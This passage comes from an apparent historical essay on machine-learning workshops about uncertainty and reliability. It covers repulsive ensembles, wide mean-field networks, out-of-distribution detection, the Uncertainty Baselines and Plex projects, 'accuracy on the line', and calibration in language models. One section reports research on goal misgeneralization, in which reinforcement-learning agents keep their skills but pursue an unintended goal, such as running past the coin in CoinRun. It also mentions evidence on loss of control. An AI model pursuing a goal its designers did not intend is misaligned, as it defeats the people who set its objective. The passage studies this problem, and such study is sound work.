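Later that day came three ten-minute talks in a row on whether Bayesian neural networks give useful uncertainty. In the first, Francesco D'Angelo proposed a way to turn an ensemble into proper Bayesian inference. Nothing in ordinary training stops the members of an ensemble from arriving at the same function. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, therefore made the members push each other apart. Each member i moves its weights w_i in the direction

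∇ log p(w_i | D) − ∇ log ρ(w_i)

The first term pulls each member towards weights with a high posterior probability. In the second, ρ is the density of the ensemble's members, estimated from how close they are to one another. Subtracting its slope pushes each member away from the others.

Suppose there is one weight and its posterior is a bell curve centred on zero with a variance of 1. The first term is −w. Without repulsion, every member moves to zero and the ensemble shows no uncertainty. If the members form a bell curve with variance v, the second term adds w/v, for a total of w(1/v − 1). An ensemble with a variance of 0.25 expands and one with a variance of 4 contracts, and both stop when v reaches 1, the correct value. D'Angelo and Fortuin showed that this works for any posterior as the number of members goes to infinity. Practical ensembles have few members, so the guarantee is less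 informative for them.

However, two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function, for example if one is a copy of the other with its hidden units in a different order. D'Angelo and Fortuin also tried repulsion between the networks' outputs. On a toy regression problem with a gap in the data, only the versions that repelled outputs became suitably uncertain in the gap, and they closely matched Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method.

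In the revised paper, they tested the method on pictures by training networks on clothing (FashionMNIST) and checking whether the networks were less certain about handwritten digits. They trained others on photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) and checked them on house numbers. The detection score in the table is the chance that an unfamiliar picture gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Uncertainty is measured either as the spread of the averaged prediction (entropy) or as how much the members disagree.

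| Training data | Ensemble | Accuracy | Detection by entropy | Detection by disagreement | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | Ordinary | 91.1% | 0.958 | 0.975 | 0.012 |
| FashionMNIST | Repulsion between weights | 91.2% | 0.960 | 0.970 | 0.014 |
| FashionMNIST | Repulsion between outputs | 91.3% | 0.971 | 0.980 | 0.015 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 85.6% | 0.843 | 0.736 | 0.049 |
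| CIFAR-10 | Repulsion between weights | 85.9% | 0.838 | 0.735 | 0.053 |
| CIFAR-10 | Repulsion between outputs | 84.9% | 0.791 | 0.758 | 0.044 |

The method helped a little on images of clothing. On photographs, repulsion between outputs improved calibration and detection by disagreement but reduced accuracy. The ordinary ensemble had the highest detection score of the three. So the version with the best claim to being Bayesian wasn't clearly the most useful.

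Later work supports the theory more than the practical advice. *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) put ensembles and variational inference in a single mathematical framework and proved that a family of interacting ensembles converges. But *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, 2023) studied nearly 600 ensembles and found that encouraging diversity often made ensembles of large networks worse, while discouraging it often did no harm. Using stronger networks usually worked better, even if they were more alike. People still use repulsion, for example in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), to sort real astronomical detections from false ones.

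### Wide networks that ignore the data

The second talk was about mean-field variational inference. In *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2021) proved that for a network with one hidden layer, the best mean-field approximation makes the same predictions regardless of the data once the layer is wide enough. Ignoring correlations, which had made the approximation overconfident in the Gaussian example, here prevents the network from learning from the data.

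The proof starts from another way of writing the evidence lower bound:

ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(D | θ)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term of the ELBO rewards fitting the data and the second penalizes moving q away from the prior. If q equals the prior, the penalty is zero and the ELBO is the same at any width. The best q must do at least as well, and the first term has an upper limit for a fixed data set, so the best q's total penalty across all the weights can't exceed some constant C, however many hidden units there are.

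Now take K hidden units. Because mean-field inference treats the weights as independent, the network's average output is

(1/√K) × Σ_k m_k a_k

where m_k is the average weight on unit k's output and a_k is the unit's average activation. The theorem assumes an activation function that is symmetric around zero, so under the prior both averages are zero. Making either of them different from zero uses up the budget. The sum therefore stays bounded as K grows, while the factor in front shrinks, and a network 100 times wider has a bound ten times smaller. The true posterior escapes this because it can correlate each unit's activation with its output weight, and their product then has a non-zero average even if neither does on its own.

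Coker and colleagues tested networks of 125 to 32,000 hidden units on three small data sets: two points, 20 noisy points from a sine wave, and 27 winning paces from Olympic marathons. The average prediction approached zero, consistent with the theorem. The variance also moved towards the prior's but remained far from it. They saw similar behaviour with ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero, and suggested that the result probably held for ReLU too.

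*Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up with new co-authors, extends the theorem to networks of any depth but gives a counterexample for ReLU, so the result does not hold in general. A ReLU unit has a positive average activation before it sees any data, so very small changes to many output weights can shift the network's output with little penalty for moving away from the prior. Such networks can still underfit. The bounds were too loose to give useful numerical estimates for networks of ordinary width, though in the experiment with two data points the prediction was within about 0.01 of the prior's once the width passed 1,000.

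The most serious challenge to a broad reading of the theorem is that variational inference now works on large networks. In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) used a variational method called IVON to train GPT-2, a language model, and ResNets, which classify images. IVON matched or beat Adam, the standard optimizer, with nearly the same amount of computation, and gave better uncertainty estimates. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about the best possible q for a particular kind of network, not about where training actually stops. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) suggests that the training algorithm favours some solutions over others, an effect that arguments about the quality of the approximation leave out.

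### Exact inference and unfamiliar inputs

In the third talk's paper, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) argued that better approximations would not help detect unfamiliar inputs if even the exact posterior did not distinguish them from familiar ones. They offered a thought experiment with just two possible functions, which differ everywhere. Data from a small region are enough to show which is right, so a Bayesian then has no uncertainty left about the function, even at inputs nothing like the data. In general, whether the functions that fit the data disagree on unfamiliar inputs depends on which functions the prior allowed.

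To rule out errors of approximation, Henning and colleagues used infinitely wide networks. These are equivalent to Gaussian processes, for which exact inference is possible in regression. A Gaussian process has a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that says how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. After one noise-free observation at x, the variance at a new input x* is

k(x*, x*) − k(x*, x)² / k(x, x)

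With the popular RBF kernel, k depends only on distance. If its length scale is 1, the variance is 0 at the observation, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and almost 1 at a distance of 3. Uncertainty is high everywhere except near the data, so it can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs.

ReLU networks have a different kernel. In a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants usually added at each layer), multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. One noise-free observation at x therefore fixes the output at 2x and 100x, so the variance there is zero. Biases weaken this effect, but the kernel still doesn't measure distance. In experiments on two clusters of points in a plane, the ReLU network's uncertainty did not follow the data well. Networks of ordinary width, sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, behaved much like the infinitely wide ones.

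Henning and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only low-dimensional problems. In a longer paper that October, *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) added that there may be a trade-off between generalization and detection. A prior that helps a network generalize does so by ruling out functions, which can remove the disagreement that would have exposed an unfamiliar input. They also complained that researchers kept using out-of-distribution detection to test approximate inference, as if the exact posterior were sure to pass. D'Angelo's paper on repulsive ensembles had used that test.

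*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) provides some evidence on the other side. It compared five Bayesian scores with four ordinary ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With 5,000 training examples or fewer, the Bayesian scores did better than their ordinary counterparts. This makes sense because the weights are most uncertain when data are scarce, but the result doesn't show that the advantage lasts with large data sets.

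Li, Lu and colleagues, including Andrew Wilson, one of Tran's co-organizers in 2018, gave a more radical reply in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). They argued that a classifier's uncertainty is the wrong quantity for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, however well it is estimated, and that larger models, more data and better treatment of epistemic uncertainty do not fix this. A digit classifier should be uncertain about a blurred 4 that might be a 9, even though the image is an ordinary input, and it may confidently classify an image of a chicken as a 2.

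## What the workshops left to research on model reliability

The evidence that these workshops influenced research on model reliability is circumstantial, because nobody can know how the field would have developed from 2015 to 2021 without them. It consists of the tools that former organizers built, the later history of papers presented at the workshops, and the people and questions that reappeared at other workshops. Most of these developments could also have had other causes.

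### Uncertainty Baselines

A new method for estimating uncertainty looks good when it is compared with a badly tuned one. In June 2021, a month before Tran's talk at ICML, Nado, Band and colleagues (2021) released *Uncertainty Baselines*, a library of well-tuned methods for comparison. Its 83 baselines covered nine tasks, such as recognizing photographs, detecting diabetic eye disease and spotting toxic comments, and 19 methods, including variational inference, deep ensembles and BatchEnsemble. Each baseline was a self-contained program that a researcher could copy and change. The measurements included running time as well as accuracy and calibration, which partly addressed Tran's complaint that papers ignored how much computation their methods needed.

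Other researchers noticed the library. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) criticized the lack of a broad comparison of methods on real applications and referred readers to Google's repository. *Benchmark for Uncertainty & Robustness in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) praised two earlier projects, evidently this library and its successor Plex, for their code and fair comparisons.

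Tran was the last author, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher, and three co-authors (Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Jasper Snoek and Kevin Murphy) had also organized workshops in one of the two series. The library provided common ways to test models under distribution shift, which the organizers had asked for in the 2020 call. But 17 of the 26 authors worked at Google, and a company team with shared code and plenty of computing power could have built it without any workshop. Another six came from Yarin Gal's group at Oxford, and Gal helped run a rival series, the Bayesian Deep Learning workshops at NeurIPS. The library is therefore weak evidence of Tran's influence as an organizer, though it is good evidence of Tran's influence as an author.

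### Plex and the meaning of reliability

A year later, Tran was first author of a more ambitious project, *Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022). The paper defined a reliable model as one that does well in three areas at once, without special adjustment for each task, and divided those areas into ten types of task.

| Area | What a reliable model does | Types of task |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Signals when its prediction may be wrong | Calibration, selective prediction, open-set recognition, label uncertainty |
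| Robust generalization | Predicts well on both familiar and shifted data | Familiar data, changed inputs, changed subpopulations |
| Adaptation | Learns from few new examples | Active learning, few-shot learning, few-shot uncertainty |

In selective prediction, the model passes its least confident cases to a person. Label uncertainty concerns images that human raters label differently. The definition of reliability also includes active learning, which was a topic at the 2018 workshop that Tran helped organize but was missing from the later ICML calls. In this respect, the definition was closer to the 2018 workshop than to the ICML ones.

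Tran and colleagues tested the definition on 40 data sets. They extended two existing model designs. The image models had 22 million to 325 million parameters, and the language models had 77 million to 880 million. The largest image pretraining set had 4 billion examples. They added BatchEnsemble and changed the final layer. One version of that layer used a Gaussian process to raise uncertainty far from the training examples, which ordinary ReLU networks often fail to do.

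On familiar images, Plex roughly halved the calibration error, which was already below 2.5%. Tran and colleagues also reported an improvement of roughly 3% on shifted images. In language, the medium-sized Plex was on average better calibrated than the large model without the added methods, so the methods improved calibration more than enlarging the network did.

Other results supported Tran's warning about scale from the year before. Each step up in model size needed about four times the computation, and the larger network tended to beat an ensemble of four smaller ones. Training loss on the largest image collection also predicted overall reliability, with a correlation of −0.98 (lower loss went with higher reliability). For the uncertainty tasks alone, the correlation was −0.76, which leaves more room for specialized methods.

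Much larger general-purpose models have since overtaken Plex. Its models had at most about a billion parameters, and the team fine-tuned them separately for each data set, mostly to choose from a fixed list of labels. Today's models write free text and carry out long tasks as agents, and a good score on classifying photographs is weak evidence that a model won't invent facts when it writes. The three-part definition has held up better than the results, because one can still test whether a language model signals uncertainty, handles unfamiliar requests and learns from a few examples.

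Plex's 26 authors all worked at Google or Oxford. They included Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani, who had spoken at two of Tran's workshops. The workshops had helped bring some of the group together in public, but many were already colleagues.

### Accuracy on the line

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues accepted more than 100 posters for the 2021 workshop. One was by Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), whose *Accuracy on the Line* asked how well a model's accuracy on familiar data predicts its accuracy on shifted data. Theory allowed almost any relationship when the two kinds of data were far apart. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, tested each on both kinds of data and plotted one accuracy against the other. In most cases the points lay close to a line:

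Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy is about eleven times as large a change on this scale as going from 50% to 51%. In the table, R² is the share of the variation on this scale that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
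| CIFAR-10 | A new test set collected in a similar way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | A new test set collected in a similar way | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Photographs from new cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Photographs from new cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

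Models still did worse on shifted data, but by a predictable amount. Making a model more accurate would be the simplest way to make it more robust if this held everywhere, but Miller and colleagues found exceptions. On Camelyon17, a collection of breast cancer tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new one.

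*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) built on the result by examining how often pairs of models give the same answer, which can be measured without labels. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement does too, so agreement can help predict accuracy on new, unlabelled data.

Three papers challenged the trend that models which do better on familiar data also do better on new data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, retrained the last layer of ten networks on Camelyon17 for different lengths of time. Within almost every network, the versions that did slightly better on familiar data did worse on data from the new hospital. Plotting all the networks together at a single training length hid this pattern. They also found inverse correlations to some extent on four of five further data sets. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024),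 in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the trend. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes the trend to the benchmarks, which often leave out the shifts that would make a model less accurate if it relied on misleading cues.

More worryingly, better models may do worse for some people, and the average can hide this. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, wrote a program that searches shifted test data for subsets where this happens. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 overall but −0.60 in a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 images.

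These numbers can both be right. Suppose a new model lowers accuracy from 70% to 68% on 77% of patients and raises it from 50% to 80% on the rest. Overall accuracy rises from about 65% to 71%, although the new model is worse for most patients.

A program that looks for negative correlations will tend to find some by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues used one set of models to choose the subsets and another to check them. Random subsets kept their positive correlation. The size of the problem varied widely, and in a test on sketches, the largest clearly negative subset had only 250 of 3,929 images. The line is still a useful description of many benchmarks, but a hospital can't rely on it to show that a more accurate model is safer for each group of patients.

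The workshop gave this work some publicity, and one of its authors, Shiori Sagawa, was also an invited speaker. But none of the authors organized the workshop, and they had finished thousands of training runs before the poster session. Tran had no visible part in the work.

### From objective robustness to goal misgeneralization

Another 2021 poster, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, described agents that keep their skills in a new environment but pursue the wrong objective. The work became well known as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the title under which the full paper, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), appeared at ICML 2022. According to a footnote, an earlier version used the term "objective robustness failure". Rohin Shah, who advised the project, proposed the new term.

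Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent avoids obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they put it somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles. The reward had been correct throughout, but "go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward in training. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

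In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had followed colour rather than shape. Whether that was a mistake depends on which one the designer wanted it to follow.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. The test compares how probable the agent's path would be if it were seeking some goal with how probable it would be if it were following a fixed rule with no goal. If the agent gets low reward but its path looks goal-directed, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. The test worked in a small grid world, but the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments.

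Later researchers looked for more examples and for remedies. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues acknowledged that they had designed many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples are little evidence of how often it happens. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposed training agents to minimize their largest regret. Regret is the gap between an agent's reward and the best possible reward. If the coin is away from the end in 1% of levels, an agent that always misses it there loses only about 1% of its average reward, but its regret on those levels is as large as it can be. Training to minimize the largest regret therefore concentrates on those levels. In grid-world experiments, this worked better than ordinary training but did not always find the ideal policy.

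The idea has reached policy documents such as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which cites the paper. It is less clear whether the idea describes a serious danger in current systems. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that many examples depend on very simple agents, and that any current language model could explain why it is a mistake to collect keys and ignore the chests they open. This objection is incomplete, because a model can explain a goal without pursuing it. But there is little evidence from larger systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found a single weak positive result, which random or inconsistent behaviour might also explain.

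The workshop contributed little to this line of research. The team met through the AI Safety Camp, a programme for people who want to work on AI safety, and posted its paper in May 2021, two months before the ICML meeting. The theoretical idea was older. Dan Hendrycks, one of the workshop's organizers, did comment on drafts. The poster shows how far the series had moved beyond calibration by then, and that its organizers were willing to show work from outside the usual academic machine learning circles.

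### The meetings that followed

AABI arguably left the most direct legacy, because the meeting continued. It became a separate symposium in 2018, and AABI's *Past Meetings* (2025) includes the NIPS workshops of 2015 to 2017 in the same history. The seventh symposium took place in Singapore in April 2025.

For 2026 the organizers renamed AABI the Symposium on Probabilistic Machine Learning (ProbML), dropping "approximate" from the title, and held it alongside ICML in Seoul. Trapp (2026), in *ProbML 2026 (former AABI) call for papers announcement*, promised a particular but "not exclusive" emphasis on Bayesian methods. Decision-making under uncertainty joined approximate inference in the main programme, and a new area covered applications to healthcare and climate change. Broderick and colleagues had asked about difficulties in applications in 2016 as a way to improve inference, but by 2026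 applications were nominally half the programme.

Tran was only one of the series' founders, and later organizers have run it far longer than Tran helped run it.

Research on distribution-free uncertainty was a separate tradition, whose methods need neither a prior nor a correct model. The best known is conformal prediction. Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts how long patients will stay. The hospital tests it on 99 past patients who were not in the training data and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is three days, the hospital reports each new prediction as plus or minus three days. A new patient's error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the interval will contain the true length of stay at least 90% of the time, even if the model is bad, though a bad model makes the intervals wide.

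The guarantee holds on average across patients and assumes that new patients resemble the old ones. Distribution shift can break it, as it can temperature scaling. The organizers of ICML's *Workshop on Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* in 2022 wanted to connect this research with applied machine learning, and wrote that no similar workshop existed at a major conference. The 2021 uncertainty workshop had included a ten-minute talk and several posters on conformal methods, but as one topic among many. The communities have mixed further since then, and the AABI proceedings in PMLR, *Symposium on Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2025), include a study of conformal prediction.

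### Calibration in language models

A classifier spreads its probability over a fixed list of labels, but a language model can express the same answer in many ways. If it gives "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" a probability of 30% each, no single sentence looks likely, although the answer has a total probability of 90%. Researchers have to decide which sentences mean the same thing before they can measure calibration. Ensembles of language models are also harder to afford, because a company that spends a great deal to train one model is unlikely to train ten.

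In 2025 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) held a workshop on uncertainty and on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Its organizers asked for efficient ways to estimate uncertainty in large models, better benchmarks, and ways to tell users how far to trust an answer. They also asked how to detect hallucinations without making a model less creative. The earlier ICML calls had included calibration and benchmarks too, but nothing equivalent to the question about detecting hallucinations.

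ICLR's workshop *Quantify Uncertainty and Hallucination in Foundation Models* involved some of the same people. Yixuan Li, an organizer of the earlier workshops from 2019 to 2021, helped run it. Jie Ren, who co-authored Uncertainty Baselines and Plex, was an invited speaker, as was Stefano Ermon, who had spoken at the 2017 workshop on implicit models. But its listed organizers also include Anastasios Angelopoulos and Stephen Bates, who work on conformal prediction, and Emtiyaz Khan, who leads a Bayesian research team at RIKEN in Japan.

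Researchers came to this subject by many routes, and Khan's group is one example. According to Team Approx-Bayes (2025), the group won both tracks of a 2021 NeurIPS competition on approximate inference and presented its solution at that year's Bayesian Deep Learning workshop. It also worked on conformal prediction and on IVON, a variational method that has been used to train GPT-2. IVON is a better argument that variational inference is still valuable than anything in the workshop calls, but it came from a team with its own history and funding.

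General growth explains much of the rest. UncertaiNLP, a workshop on uncertainty in language processing, nearly doubled in size from its first meeting in 2024 to its second in 2025. The organizers of another workshop, at ICML, asked for ways to calibrate language models, detect unfamiliar inputs and express uncertainty in words, without tying these aims to Bayesian methods. Once millions of people were asking chatbots questions, companies and researchers had reason to care whether a confident answer was correct.

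Bayesian researchers are still debating what they have to offer. *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI* (2026) announced an October 2026 meeting in Edinburgh, following similar meetings in 2024 and 2025. The organizers included Vincent Fortuin, who had worked on repulsive ensembles and helped open the 2025 AABI symposium.
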